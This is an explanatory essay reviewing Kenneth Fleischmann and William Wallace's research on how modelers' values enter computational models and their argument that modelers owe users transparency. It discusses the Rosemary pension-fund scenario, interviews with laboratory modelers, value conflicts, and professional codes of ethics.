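# Kenneth Fleischmann and William Wallace on values and transparency in computational modeling

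## The 2005 argument that modelers owe users transparency

A computational model is a computer program that represents part of the world to predict, explain or recommend a decision. The people who act on its results often did not help build it. Between 2005 and 2017, Kenneth R. Fleischmann and William A. Wallace studied how model builders' values enter their models, and argued that builders owe users a model they can understand.

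Wallace is an operations researcher, a specialist in using mathematical models to improve organizations' decisions. He recounts in Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Celebrating Al Wallace's Career as an Industrial Engineer* that he came to Rensselaer in 1960, finished his doctorate in 1965 and stayed on the faculty until he retired. In 1994 he edited *Ethics in Modeling*, a collection on the harm models can do when builders or users overlook the values and assumptions behind them. The University of Texas at Austin's profile *Ken Fleischmann* lists Fleischmann's 1999 degree in computer science and anthropology and his 2004 Rensselaer doctorate in science and technology studies, the study of how science, technology and society shape one another. He now chairs UT Austin's information department.

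Fleischmann and Wallace made their argument in *A Covenant with Transparency*, a 2005 article in *Communications of the ACM*. The article concerns decision support models, which compare options and produce a recommendation or a ranking. In *Models, Values, and Disasters* (2019), Michael Veatch writes that these models usually have decision variables, constraints that limit the choices, and an objective function that scores the results. Values can enter through any of these. For example, an airline that schedules flight crews may add the constraint that nobody spends more than two weekends a month away from home. Values enter most plainly through the objective function, because whoever writes it decides what counts as a good result.

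Fleischmann and Wallace distinguish four parties to a computational model: the modeler who builds it, the client who commissions it, the user who works with it, and those affected by its results. A model is a black box to a user who can see its inputs and outputs but not its logic. *Ensuring Transparency in Computational Modeling* (2009) defines the opposite quality, transparency, as the capacity of a model to be clearly understood by everyone with a stake in it, above all its users. Under this definition, publishing all of a program's code may not make it transparent, because users have to understand its logic, which they can do without reading the code.

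### Mason's two covenants

The term "covenant" comes from Richard Mason, who wrote a chapter of *Ethics in Modeling*. The book grew out of a workshop at Rensselaer. Brans and Gallo date the workshop to 1989 in *Ethics in OR/MS*, while Saul Gass, an operations researcher who took part, dates it to 1990 in *Model World* (1994). The participants agreed that model builders should be honest, use accurate data, represent reality as faithfully as possible and make a model's limitations clear to its user. As Brans and Gallo read them, most contributors also thought a good model was objective, with nobody's values in it.

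Mason's chapter doesn't fit that last view well. Under his covenant with reality, the modeler promises to understand the problem as it exists and to represent its most important features accurately. Under his covenant with values, the modeler promises to serve the client's goals and vision loyally. Brans and Gallo also quote a promise that actions based on the model will have the effect the client wants, which Mason seems to have included in the other two.

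Both covenants are promises that an expert makes to a client or user who usually lacks the expertise. Those who cannot follow the model have to trust that the modeler kept the promises, and Fleischmann and Wallace set out to give them a way to check.

### The Rosemary scenario

Fleischmann and Wallace make their case through the hypothetical example of Rosemary M., who has managed pension accounts for ten years, with growing success, and now runs the pension fund of a major automotive company. A year ago her employer bought an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's reasoning. Each week she enters current figures for key economic indicators and receives a set of recommended actions.

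This week every indicator she has come to trust points to a long and serious fall in the stock market, and she wants to reduce the fund's stock holdings. The system recommends raising them to 90% of the portfolio. She rechecks her figures and gets the same answer. Because she does not know how the system reasons, she cannot tell whether it is reasoning better than she is or malfunctioning.

She can follow the system's recommendation or reject it, and the market can rise, as the recommendation implies, or fall. Fleischmann and Wallace identify something that can count against her in each of these four cases.

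| | The model is right and the market rises | The model is wrong and the market falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Rosemary follows it** | The fund gains, but others can dismiss her as a mere implementer of the model. | The fund loses, and she looks incompetent for following a flawed model. |
| **Rosemary defies it** | The fund misses the rise. She takes the blame and may lose her job, despite her record. | The fund avoids the loss, but others may call her a risk taker who happened to be right this time. |

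Two of these outcomes are good for the pensioners. But the table shows how each outcome affects Rosemary's standing, and her job is in jeopardy only when she defies a system that proves right. A manager who wants to protect her own position therefore has a motive to follow the system even when she believes it is wrong.

The scenario comes from a 1994 video workshop, also called "Ethics in Modeling", which Wallace organized with Gass, the computer ethicist Deborah Johnson, John Little and Warren Walker. The National Science Foundation funded it with a $9,997 grant, and the organizers planned for participants at four sites, one of them in the Netherlands, to discuss four cases. Rosemary's case was a prompt for discussion, so it shows how opacity could trap a user but isn't evidence of how often that happens.

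### From the scenario to a duty

Without the story, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Other people hold users responsible for the decisions they make with a model.
2. Nobody can fairly carry that responsibility without the means to make an informed decision.
3. A black box denies the user those means.

Modelers therefore owe users a transparent model.

Fleischmann and Wallace base the first premise on a 1995 article by Johnson and John Mulvey. The pensioners have no relationship with the modelers or the software. They deal with Rosemary, at the company that controls their account. Fleischmann and Wallace base the second premise on the "reasonable person" doctrine from a book that Mason co-wrote. Under this doctrine, whoever gives information should give enough for a reasonable person to decide.

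The conclusion does not quite follow. If responsibility without information is unfair, Rosemary's employer could remove the responsibility instead, by requiring managers to follow the system and making the company answerable for the result. Or it could promise not to punish a manager who departs from the system and records her reasons. Either policy would deal with the worst cell in the table without making the model transparent. Fleischmann and Wallace prefer transparency because they also assume that users should keep their autonomy. They write that models should help users and that without transparency power stays with the designers, a point they take from a chapter Wallace wrote with Edith Leet for the 1994 book. Someone who would be content for Rosemary to become an implementer, as long as the pensioners did well, has less reason to accept the argument.

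Johnson later argued that accountability needs more than openness. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making* (2022), she describes accountability as a social practice that requires actors who must explain themselves, forums that judge their explanations, shared norms, and sanctions. On this view, a transparent system would give Rosemary an explanation to offer her employer, but whether her employer accepted it would still depend on the employer's norms.

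Fleischmann and Wallace add a third duty, the covenant with transparency, to Mason's covenants with reality and with values, mainly so that clients and users can check the other two. The 90% recommendation might rest on a factor that Rosemary has overlooked, on missing data or a fault, or on a preference for extreme risk that Fleischmann and Wallace suppose she does not share. The output is the same in each case. If she could see how the model represents the market, she could judge whether it meets the covenant with reality, and if she could see how it weighs risk, she could judge whether it meets the covenant with values.

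### Education, ease of use and design

A profession's code of ethics is an obvious place for such a duty, but operations research had few codes to build on. Gass complained in 1994 that neither of the two American societies in the field had one, and Brans and Gallo knew of only one national society, Japan's, that had adopted one by 2003. Fleischmann and Wallace turned to the 1992 ACM code, which they considered a strong starting point with a weakness. Under imperative 2.7, members should improve public understanding of computing. Under imperative 3.6, leaders should create opportunities for people in their organizations to learn the principles and limitations of computer systems. Fleischmann and Wallace object that both imperatives rely on education, which leaves the work of understanding to people who may not want, or be able, to do a modeler's job. They ask why modelers would be needed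 if everyone had to learn what modelers know.

This criticism is fair to the two imperatives but too hard on the code as a whole. Imperative 1.3 required full disclosure of all pertinent system limitations and problems. Imperative 2.5 required members to give employers, clients, users and the public objective and credible evaluations, and 3.4 made leaders responsible for ensuring that users and others affected by a system could state their needs during its design. A modeler who obeyed 1.3 would have told Rosemary about the system's known weaknesses. But the third covenant does add something, because no imperative in the code, which the ACM revised in 2018, required a system whose reasoning she could follow when it surprised her.

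Ease of use is no substitute for understanding, and Fleischmann and Wallace think it often works against it. Leet and Wallace had argued that user-friendly software may lead more and more people to know less about what goes on inside it. Sherry Turkle, who writes on computers and identity, had pointed out that transparency in computing originally meant being able to see a system's inner workings. Rosemary's system is easy to use. She types in some figures every week and gets instructions back, but this teaches her nothing she can use when she disagrees with them.

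The authors propose three design measures, for which they credit a personal communication from Mason.

- Modelers should document a model thoroughly, in straightforward English, so that people who did not build it can understand it.
- They should state its assumptions about reality and values explicitly, in a form that others can test.
- They should let users inspect its individual elements. The example is a 2002 dissertation by A. W. Crapo, who used the Semantic Web, a way of linking information by its meaning, to let users explore the content of a model.

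How much such measures help depends on the audience. The US Energy Information Administration has opened the code of its national energy model and documented it in great detail. Even so, *A New Generation of Energy-Economy Modeling at the U.S. Energy Information Administration* (2025) admits that old code in several programming languages and custom-built data pipelines can be difficult for outsiders to follow. The paper also defines transparency by what other modelers can readily understand, a standard that would not help Rosemary much.

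Diekmann (2011), in *Moral Mid-Level Principles in Modeling*, sets a more workable standard for users, who should know how the model works, what it assumes, which problems it suits and what its restrictions are, but need not know as much as the modeler. Fleischmann and Wallace go further, writing that even non-experts can understand the inner workings of a transparent model. They did not test this claim in 2005, and experiments on whether transparency helps users came later.

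### Whether a track record would be enough

The third premise looks the most vulnerable. People rely on many instruments they cannot explain, and if the expert system had been right for years, Rosemary might be informed enough without seeing inside it. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) defend a similar view of computer simulations. They argue that results deserve trust when a reliable process produces them, and that evidence of reliability can come from verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and failed uses, and expert knowledge. Users do not need to examine the workings themselves. If Rosemary had had such evidence covering earlier crashes, she could have deferred to the system with good reason, and the premise would be false as stated.

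Rosemary has far less, since one year of weekly use yields about fifty recommendations, all from a single stretch of the market. Durán (2025) argues in *Beyond transparency* that reliability means a tendency to be right over an appropriate range of cases, which is more than a good record so far. He shows how accuracy can mislead with a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort more than 1,850 ID photographs into criminals and non-criminals. By his account, it was right about 95% of the time. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, accuracy dropped to 48%, a sign that the first result was not due to overfitting. Durán concludes that nobody is justified in believing someone is a criminal because of their facial traits, however accurate the sorting. He adds that inspecting the network's functions would not have justified the belief either, so the example also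 poses a difficulty for Fleischmann and Wallace. Rosemary would need some knowledge of markets from outside the program to judge what she saw inside it, and she has that knowledge.

A track record is weakest as evidence that a system keeps the covenant with values. A system that took extreme risks could do very well through a long rise in the market, and its record would not show how large a loss it would risk. Rosemary also has to give reasons to other people. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) traces the whole worry about opacity to the practice of asking for reasons, in which people want a justification for a decision as well as a causal account of it. If retirees' income has just fallen, telling them that the system has usually been right gives them some justification, but a weak one.

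The retirees are in a different position from Rosemary. According to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), ordinary people subject to an algorithmic decision cannot reasonably be expected to evaluate a model's reliability, because this takes statistical and computational expertise. Experts have to evaluate it, and the public is entitled to assurance that they have. An independent audit is probably more useful to the retirees than a view of the model's workings. The 2005 argument is strongest for users like Rosemary, who know enough about the subject to challenge the model's results.

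### When client and user disagree

Mason's covenant with values binds the modeler to the client. Fleischmann and Wallace repeat this, but later they have users look into the model to see how its values match their own. Rosemary's values may well differ from the client's. Suppose her employer wants an aggressive fund and told the modelers so. A system that puts 90% into stocks would then keep the covenant with values, and a transparent version would show Rosemary only that she and her employer want different things. She could object with better arguments, but the modelers would have no reason under any of the three covenants to change the system.

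Mason had recognized a related problem, that a modeler's conscience may reject the client's values. Brans and Gallo report that he described two positions without openly choosing between them. The first makes the modeler responsible for scientific precision but not for the client's values or use of the model, while the second makes the modeler responsible for the total effect on humankind. In the same 1994 book, Jonathan Rosenhead wrote that modelers' clients are almost exclusively the managements of large, hierarchical organizations. If he was right, loyalty to the client mostly strengthens people who already have power, and the pensioners have no covenant of their own because they don't commission models.

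The wider field shared this weakness. In *Operational research and ethics*, Ormerod and Ulrich (2013) reviewed the field's journals and concluded that most contributions on ethics tell practitioners little about how to handle ethical conflicts. Transparency can reveal such a conflict while there is still time to argue about it, but someone then has to decide whose values prevail.

### Values that nobody has noticed

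Bringing values into the open also assumes that someone knows they are there. The philosopher Nancy Tuana raised this in *Coupled Ethical-Epistemic Analysis in Teaching Ethics* (2015), a column in *Communications of the ACM*. She applauded the covenants, including the third, and added that "users (and modelers) are not always aware of relevant values." (In her wording Mason's second covenant is owed to a model's intended users, and the client has dropped out of it.)

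Her example is a debate among scientists of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change over whether data on melting ice sheets were robust enough to include in their models of sea-level rise. Leaving the data out protected the robustness of the evidence but might have reduced the models' predictive power. Choosing between these two epistemic values, or standards for good knowledge, also meant choosing which kind of error to risk and who would bear the consequences, though the choice can look purely technical. A projection without the ice sheets may underreport how far the sea will rise, and communities use such projections to decide how to adapt.

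This is a problem for the second of the three design measures. A modeler can fully and honestly document the omission of ice-sheet data without recognizing it as a value judgment, and a coastal planner who reads the documentation can miss it too. Tuana's remedy is largely education, which Fleischmann and Wallace had found inadequate in the ACM code, but she would teach different people. Engineers would learn to spot the values in their own work, and trained philosophers and social scientists would join their research teams. She also recommends values-informed mental models, a technique researchers use to find out what the users and modelers in a particular decision believe, what they infer from those beliefs and what they care about.

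## What modelers at a corporate laboratory said, 2005 to 2009

Fleischmann and Wallace started asking working modelers about their values roughly ten years before Tuana recommended something similar. Their 2005 argument relied on the hypothetical Rosemary, and many contributors to *Ethics in Modeling* also used hypothetical or anecdotal examples. In their 2009 article from this work, *Ensuring Transparency in Computational Modeling*, they call that collection a valuable starting point and say that empirical data are the best way to address why and how to make models transparent.

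Interviews are better suited to the "how" of transparency than to the "why". If a modeler gives a reason for transparency, we learn that at least one modeler holds it, but we still need an argument to show that it is a good reason.

### One laboratory and four methods

The National Science Foundation funded the fieldwork. In the grant's abstract, available on the research funding database Grantome, the two investigators describe an exploratory study of a single computational modeling laboratory, intended to try out their methods and collect useful data. The laboratory belonged to a corporation that they do not name. They used surveys, interviews, focus groups and participant observation, in which researchers spend time among the people they study and watch them work.

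They set out with three hypotheses.

- The values in the models would partly match those that sociologists and scholars of science and technology had already described, and others would be specific to modeling.
- The ethical frameworks of the organization and the profession would partly determine which values modelers built in.
- Those values would partly determine whether a model succeeded as a product.

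All three contain the phrase "partially, but not fully", which makes them hard to refute. Almost any result between no connection and a perfect match would fit.

They presented their exploratory work in *Ethical implications of values embedded in computational models* (2006) at the annual meeting of the American Society for Information Science and Technology in Austin. A follow-up grant began in March 2007. They report three findings from the corporate laboratory in its abstract, which is also on Grantome.

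### Embedded and contextual values

The first finding is that both embedded and contextual values affect how people design and use computational models. Embedded values are in the model, for example in its assumptions or in what it optimizes. Contextual values belong to the people and organizations around it. In Rosemary's case, a preference for extreme risk inside the expert system would be an embedded value. Her employer's readiness to blame a manager who defies the system would be a contextual value, and she would not find it even if she read the whole program. The original hypotheses mentioned only embedded values, so Fleischmann and Wallace probably added contextual values because of what they found at the laboratory.

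Brey (2009), a philosopher of technology, explains that the embedded values approach involves identifying tendencies that appear across a variety of uses of a system and evaluating them morally. Under this approach, the design and operation of computer systems have moral consequences, but the systems themselves are not held responsible.

The second finding is that organizational culture plays a key role in the modeling process. One laboratory is weak evidence for this, because without comparing it to a laboratory with a different culture, researchers cannot tell which habits come from this employer and which ones modelers have everywhere. Fleischmann and Wallace wrote that they needed more sites to determine whether the three findings held generally, and they turned them into hypotheses for studies of an academic and a government laboratory.

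The third finding is that values help shape the success of models as products. The evidence Fleischmann and Wallace published for this in 2009 consists of modelers' accounts of their own projects. It includes no measure of success and no example of a transparent model that failed.

### The reasons modelers gave

The 2009 article draws on fourteen semi-structured interviews, in which interviewers prepare questions but can follow up on the answers. The interviewers asked about values in general and did not mention transparency or any other particular value, but some modelers brought up transparency themselves. Fleischmann and Wallace do not say how many, only that enough did for it to emerge as an important value. Unprompted answers are stronger evidence than agreement with a leading question, but the investigators had already published an argument for transparency, and some participants may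 have known that.

Fleischmann and Wallace sort the modelers' reasons for transparency into political, economic and legal ones. The political reasons concern users' power over their own work. One modeler wanted users to understand the tradeoffs clearly so that they could make an informed decision. Another had disliked a proposal to turn a manual process into a black box, and explained, "I don't like taking things away from people who know what they're doing." A third said that users want an explanation you could give their mother. Fleischmann and Wallace take this to mean that users want to be able to explain outcomes to the people affected, but the modeler may only have meant that users like simple explanations.

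The economic reasons for transparency concern benefits to the firm. One modeler described a visualization that let the corporation show its customers why it had made a decision. Fleischmann and Wallace infer that customers who understand such decisions will have a longer and more profitable relationship with the corporation, but they give no figures. Another modeler said that dealmakers, who earn commission, want "a complete black box" and can make a lot of money with one, while the corporation suffers if the price is too low or too high. With a transparent model, colleagues can detect when a dealmaker is serving himself at the firm's expense. "We hate black boxes," he added. "That's my value." Fleischmann and Wallace report that the transparent solution was a financial success, again without figures.

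This example differs from the political ones because the black box seems to be, at least in part, the dealmaker's own judgment. The modeler complained that people don't understand how they are making decisions and thought some science would help. The model made a person's reasoning visible to his employer. It probably also reduced an experienced employee's discretion, which the modeler who defended the manual process had tried to protect. Transparency can therefore strengthen users or the managers who supervise them, depending on who can see what. The 2005 argument relies on users' autonomy, so it gives little support to transparency as a means of supervision.

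The legal reason for transparency came from a modeler whose users had to be able to justify their decisions in court, so the model could not be a black box. This reason depends least on goodwill, because a legal requirement binds even modelers who don't care about the user's standing. The political reasons matter only to modelers who do, and a firm has no economic reason to be transparent where opacity is more profitable.

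### From defining the problem to using the model

To explain how modelers pursue transparency, Fleischmann and Wallace divide the work into five stages, which they take from the operations researcher Thomas Willemain.

In the first stage, *problem context*, the modeler defines the problem. Fleischmann and Wallace want transparency to be a goal from this point on, because users' needs can limit the choice of technique, as their legal needs did in the court case.

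In the next stage, *model structure*, the modeler works out a conceptual model and chooses a modeling paradigm, or general technique. One modeler preferred Bayesian models, which revise probabilities in light of evidence, and called them a "nice white box" that could use both data and expert knowledge. Another had considered only easily explained paradigms for the primary model. The choice of paradigm is probably the most important in the five stages, since a technique that nobody can explain at the start is unlikely to become clear once it is running as software.

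During *model realization*, the modeler fits the model to data and builds it as a program. The modelers thought users needed to know less about this stage. One said that how the algorithms were defined was no secret, but users did not need to extract them from the software. Another expected users to have an overview but not the details.

*Model assessment*, the fourth stage, tests whether the model is valid and useful. One modeler built an interpretable model as the primary one, then built an opaque model and "used the more black box stuff as a check on the primary." This lets users rely on a model they can understand while still benefiting from what an opaque technique can detect. If the two models agree, the modeler has some assurance that the interpretable one has not missed much. If they disagree, the modeler still doesn't know which is wrong, and Fleischmann and Wallace don't report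 whether the two disagreed. Another modeler worried about users who operate equipment in ways its designers did not intend because they know less about its limitations. Users who help to assess a model also need to know its limitations.

In the last stage, *model implementation*, people use the model. One modeler had no doubt that keeping a project open had made users view it more favorably, and another described using transparency to prevent fraud.

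The advice is sensible, but it is based on only a few remarks for each stage. Fleischmann and Wallace took the five stages from Willemain's work rather than from the interviews, so the interviews don't show that these modelers worked in that order.

### Logic and code

Fleischmann and Wallace agree with the modelers that users need a program's logic more than its code. Kathleen Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), a paper in the philosophy of science, helps to test this view by separating three kinds of knowledge about a program.

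- **Functional transparency** is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the program turns an input into an output.
- **Structural transparency** is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm.
- **Run transparency** is knowledge of the program as it ran on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data.

Creel argues that having any one of these does not guarantee another. The corporate modelers wanted to give their users something like functional transparency.

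This seems right as a way of explaining a result. Creel argues that when a program diagnoses a patient, a step-by-step record of its calculations would be useless to doctors, who get more from a short list of the symptoms that mattered most.

Some errors can't be found by studying a model's logic, however well someone understands it. For example, scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, implemented the same model with two standard software packages, compared the results, and found coding errors that other cosmologists had not noticed. The data can also be at fault. Programs that predict whether a defendant will reoffend often use the number of prior arrests, and where the chance of arrest for the same crime differs by race, the scores take on that bias. As Creel points out, neither the algorithm nor the code reveals this, so someone has to know where the data came from.

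The logic that modelers describe to users may also differ from the logic that the program follows. Large climate models accumulate kludges, which are local fixes that make the code work but have no theoretical justification. Creel notes that kludges may alter the algorithm itself. A modeler's explanation could then be clear and honest but describe a tidier model than the one users have.

Suppose Rosemary had known the logic of her expert system. She could have worked out roughly what it should recommend and suspected a fault when it recommended something else, but she would probably have needed a specialist to find the fault. (Creel limits her analysis to skilled and knowledgeable people, so she leaves open how much a pension manager could follow.)

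Specialists need more than the logic, which raises the question of whether modelers should disclose their full code. Kijowski (2011), in *Responsible Conduct of Research with Computational Models and Simulations*, drew on interviews with nineteen experts about ethical issues in their own research. He thought that most earlier writing on the ethics of modeling had concentrated on operations research and decision support, so he looked at models in science and engineering. He described researchers' responsibilities from formulating the mathematics to maintaining the finished model, including disclosing assumptions and methods. A researcher can state every assumption and still keep the code private, and Kijowski and his advisers, Harry Dankowicz and Michael Loui, treated disclosure of the full code as a separate question.

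Specialists in infectious disease have since taken firmer positions. The guidelines in *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research* ask modelers to release their code or explain why they are withholding it. One accepted reason is concern that others will use the model as a black box, without understanding its principles and limitations. Releasing code can therefore spread the problem that worried Fleischmann and Wallace. *A meta-epidemiological assessment of transparency indicators of infectious disease models* is stricter and suggests that nobody should take a model seriously in influential decisions unless its code and data are public.

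Even then, few people could use the code of a large model. *Simulation Modeling and Metamodeling to Inform National and International HIV Policies* describes CEPAC, an HIV model with more than 30,000 lines of code and more than 28,000 input parameters. Outside collaborators usually train in person for three to twelve months before they work with it.

The modelers' view therefore holds for users but not for everyone with a stake in a model. Users can manage with the logic alone if someone competent and independent has examined the code and data. In the 2009 article, the modelers check their own work, and Fleischmann and Wallace mention no outside reviewer.

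### Modelers speaking for users

Fleischmann and Wallace acknowledge that their sample was modest in size and that participants selected themselves, and they offer the study as an example of how some modelers work. A few real cases are enough to support their claim that modelers can deliberately design for transparency, but they are little evidence of how common that attitude is. People who volunteer for a study of values may care more about openness than their colleagues do. Mozilla Foundation's *AI Transparency in Practice*, by contrast, found that people who build AI systems focused mainly on accuracy and debugging, and less on helping users and those affected to understand decisions.

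The quotations are harder to judge because Fleischmann and Wallace attribute about fifteen statements to modelers without numbering the speakers or explaining how they chose the statements. A reader cannot tell whether the statements come from most of the fourteen participants or only a few. Fleischmann and Wallace close with a modeler who said, "I just do what I think is the right thing," and added that this was probably what values are. Although the remark is about values in general, they conclude that the modelers who took part consider making models transparent to be "doing the right thing", even though by their own account some participants never raised the subject.

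A larger gap is that the article quotes no users. Its evidence that users wanted explanations and liked open projects comes from modelers. The modelers may be right, but someone who has worked hard to make a model clear is not the best judge of whether it is clear, and confused users may not admit their confusion. Participant observation could at least have shown whether the modelers did what they described, but the 2009 article uses only the interviews. To find out whether transparency helps users, researchers would have to give some users a transparent model and others an opaque one, and compare their decisions.

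## Value conflicts and codes of ethics in three laboratories, 2007 to 2018

Fleischmann and Wallace used the follow-up grant to add an academic and a government laboratory to the corporate one so they could compare organizational cultures. In the abstract on Grantome, they planned to visit each new laboratory three times over a year, using the same four methods as before, and proposed three hypotheses.

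- Embedded and contextual values play important roles in every stage of the modeling process.
- These values have ties to organizational and professional cultures.
- They influence the success of the modeling process as well as the success of models as products.

The hypotheses no longer include the phrase "partially, but not fully", which makes them easier to refute. For example, if values played no part in fitting a model to data, the claim that they matter in every stage would be false. If modelers in all three laboratories had the same values, the tie between values and organizational culture would be doubtful. The hypothesis about success still lacks a measure of success.

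### Conflicts within the modeling process

In *Value Conflicts in Computational Modeling*, Fleischmann and Wallace (2010) used interviews from all three laboratories to examine which value conflicts influence success. In the abstract, they name three key conflicts within the modeling process: timeliness against completeness, innovation against reliability, and honesty against obedience. Rosemary's expert system can illustrate these conflicts, but the details below are hypothetical and come from neither the 2005 scenario nor the laboratories.

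Suppose Rosemary's employer wants the system by the end of the quarter, but the modelers need another two months to add data from earlier market crashes. She can have a system built without that data on time, or manage the fund without the system while they finish. Academic modelers probably face the same choice when they decide whether a model is ready to publish. In *Engineering Privacy by Design*, a study of how software engineers think about privacy, Bednar, Spiekermann and Langheinrich (2019) mention both fast publication and fast product innovation when they summarize the 2010 conflicts.

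Innovation and reliability conflict when modelers must choose between a new technique that might detect unnoticed patterns and an old one whose failures they know well. A corporate laboratory may prefer the new technique because it distinguishes the product from its competitors, and an academic laboratory may prefer it because journals rarely publish routine applications. Rosemary would bear much of the risk in either case.

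Honesty conflicts with obedience if a manager tells a modeler not to document that the system is untested on a falling market. Bednar and colleagues describe some outside evidence on how technical staff respond to such conflicts, from research by Szekely, who interviewed twelve IT professionals and surveyed 1,076 in Hungary and the Netherlands. Most agreed with the privacy decisions made in their projects and said they would voice any disagreement, but most would still carry out a decision they disagreed with. Those answers concern privacy, and people may not act as they say they would. Still, they suggest that professionals often obey even after objecting, and the objection doesn't help users if only the manager hears it.

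### Conflicts between the parties

The other three conflicts affect how well models succeed as products. They are between modelers and their organization, modelers and clients, and clients and users.

A modeler could, for example, clash with the organization by wanting to publish a method that the company prefers to keep secret, or with a client who wants a forecast without its margin of error because a single number is easier to persuade a board with. In an actual case that comes close to a conflict between client and user, the dealmaker at the corporate laboratory's parent company wanted a black box and his employer did not.

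Fleischmann and Wallace framed the covenant with transparency as a way for clients and users to check the modeler. The conflicts complicate this by giving clients and users reasons to keep things from each other. An employer that wants every fund manager to make the same decisions may prefer a system its managers cannot question, and the employer pays the modelers. If the client does not want the system explained to Rosemary, the modeler must either explain it anyway, which is disloyal under the covenant with values, or keep quiet, which breaks the covenant with transparency.

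Always putting users first would be too simple a way to settle this, even though the 2005 argument rests on the blame that users bear, because the dealmaker was a user who preferred opacity. A better rule might be that modelers owe an explanation to whoever has to answer for a decision or pay for it. That would protect Rosemary and would also protect the corporation from the dealmaker, though users might be supervised more closely.

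Transparency also favors some values over others when they conflict during the modeling process. Clear documentation takes time that a deadline may not allow, and a modeler who discloses a weakness against orders puts honesty above obedience. Telling modelers to be transparent therefore indicates roughly which values to favor, but not how long a delay or how serious a breach with an employer they should accept.

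None of the three pairs includes the people affected by a model, even though Fleischmann and Wallace mention them in the same abstract as a group with its own values. This may be because the interviews took place in laboratories, where modelers argue with managers, clients and sometimes users but seldom meet the people their models affect. A conflict with people who never learn that a model exists would be unlikely to come up in an interview about the modeler's work, and it might not make the model less successful as a product.

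### How the three laboratories differed

Fleischmann, Wallace and Justin Grimes then compared the laboratories statistically in *Computational Modeling and Human Values* (2011). They combined modelers' assessments of their own values with a measure of how often values occurred within specific organizational contexts, and found statistically significant differences between the laboratories on both. Researchers in the academic laboratory placed a higher value on creativity and a lower value on conformity and related values. The investigators also used the interviews to explain the differences.

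The abstract gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the differences, so the statistically significant differences could be small. It also does not name the inventory of values, though the terms match those of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who sorts human values into ten broad types. He places obedience under conformity, and creativity under self-direction, the wish to think and act independently.

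If that is the sense intended, the result is relevant to the conflict between honesty and obedience. A modeler who values both feels torn when a manager asks for silence, while one who cares little for obedience may not feel torn but is more likely to clash openly with the organization. The academic laboratory might therefore have fewer private dilemmas and more arguments, though the comparison of values does not test this.

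The comparison supports the hypothesis that values are tied to organizational culture, but it does not explain why. Universities may teach modelers to value creativity, or people who already value it may choose to work at universities. A manager could change modelers' values by changing the culture in the first case but would have to hire different people in the second. With only one laboratory of each kind, the cause could also be something particular to that laboratory, such as its field or the age of its staff. Fleischmann and colleagues claim only that the modelers in these three organizations differ, and leave generalizations about types of organization to studies of more sites.

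Fleischmann, Wallace and Grimes took a more hopeful view of values in *How values can reduce conflicts in the design process* (2011), a paper for a New Orleans conference that October. As the title indicates, they treated values as a means of reducing conflict as well as a source of it. For example, a team that has agreed at the start to put reliability first might have less to argue about when somebody proposes an untested technique near the deadline. Such an agreement would help less in a conflict between client and user, who may never meet.

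### Who should write a code of ethics

A professional code could give modelers something to cite when a manager or client asks them to hide a model's weakness. Fleischmann, Wallace and Grimes (2010) used results from the fieldwork to discuss such codes in *The Values of Computational Modelers and Professional Codes of Ethics*. They quoted a modeler who said that models have to be accurate and useful, did not want to "lead people along the wrong path", and considered it essential to ground models in a code of ethics.

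For *The Societal Responsibilities of Computational Modelers* (2017), Fleischmann, Hui and Wallace surveyed modelers and interviewed some of them. In the survey, modelers' values were related to their experiences with, and attitudes toward, codes of ethics. Two prominent themes in the interviews were that modelers should be faithful to reality and to users' values, and that codes should be built from the bottom up.

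The theme of faithfulness closely resembles Mason's two covenants, except that the loyalty is to users rather than to the client. If modelers really think of users first, then when clients and users conflict, modelers sympathize with the users but are under contract to the clients. Transparency is not one of the two themes. The interviewees didn't necessarily reject it, but this duty, which Fleischmann and Wallace had proposed in 2005, was apparently less prominent than the two they had inherited from Mason.

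The investigators' wish for codes of ethics from the bottom up departs from their earlier position. In the abstract of the 2007 grant on Grantome, they wrote that managers must take responsibility for making and enforcing ethical standards, while modelers should be encouraged to follow organizational and professional codes. Modelers who write their own code of ethics can draw on conflicts they have lived through, and they may feel more bound by it. But because they are setting rules for themselves, the code could easily require no more than they already find convenient, unless users and the people affected have a say.

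The National Training and Simulation Association (NTSA) already publishes a code for simulation modelers, the *Simulationist Code of Ethics*. One clause commits members to treat employees, clients, users, colleagues and employers fairly. A rule this general can settle little, because when a client wants to keep something from a user, it requires the simulationist to be fair to both but does not resolve the conflict between them.

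### From a correlation to a duty

In *The Societal Responsibilities of Computational Modelers*, Fleischmann, Hui and Wallace also suggest that people who value universalism and benevolence may have a particular duty to act on those values by advocating and helping to develop a code of ethics. In Schwartz's theory, universalism is concern for the welfare of all people and for nature, and benevolence is concern for the people one is close to.

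The reasoning seems to be that a bottom-up code needs volunteers, and that people with these values are the most likely to want one. It is therefore sensible to ask them first, but a correlation cannot show that they have a duty. It also cannot show that the values came first, since working under a code might change what people value.

What these modelers value does not by itself establish what they ought to do. Integrity, the idea that people should act on the values they profess, might connect the two, but then a modeler who values power above all would have a duty to pursue it, which nobody in this debate wants to say. If universalism creates a duty because everyone's welfare really matters, then modelers who are indifferent to that welfare have the duty too.

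A more modest case for the authors' suggestion is that people who already understand a problem and care about it can often do more with less effort, and many moral views give more responsibility to those who can help easily. The word "particular" also leaves room for a general duty that all modelers share. Even so, a code written only by willing modelers would represent the profession poorly, and those who most need it would have had the least part in writing it. Benevolence is also an odd basis for a duty to the public. The people closest to a modeler are colleagues and perhaps clients, so benevolence in Schwartz's sense could strengthen loyalty to them to the detriment of strangers who bear the results.

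### The revised ACM code and a test of its effect

In *Ensuring Transparency in Computational Modeling*, Fleischmann and Wallace called for organizational and professional codes, such as the ACM's, to incorporate transparency. The ACM revised its code in 2018, for the first time since 1992. Principle 1.3 now asks computing professionals to be transparent and to tell the appropriate parties about a system's relevant capabilities, limitations and potential problems. The 1992 version already required disclosure of limitations and problems, so the change is modest. Transparency had become a common demand in computing by then, so the word's appearance in the revised code is not evidence that Fleischmann and Wallace influenced it.

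The new wording would help Rosemary if she counts as an appropriate party, but the principle leaves that to the professional's judgment. A client who wants to withhold information from users could insist that disclosure to the client is enough.

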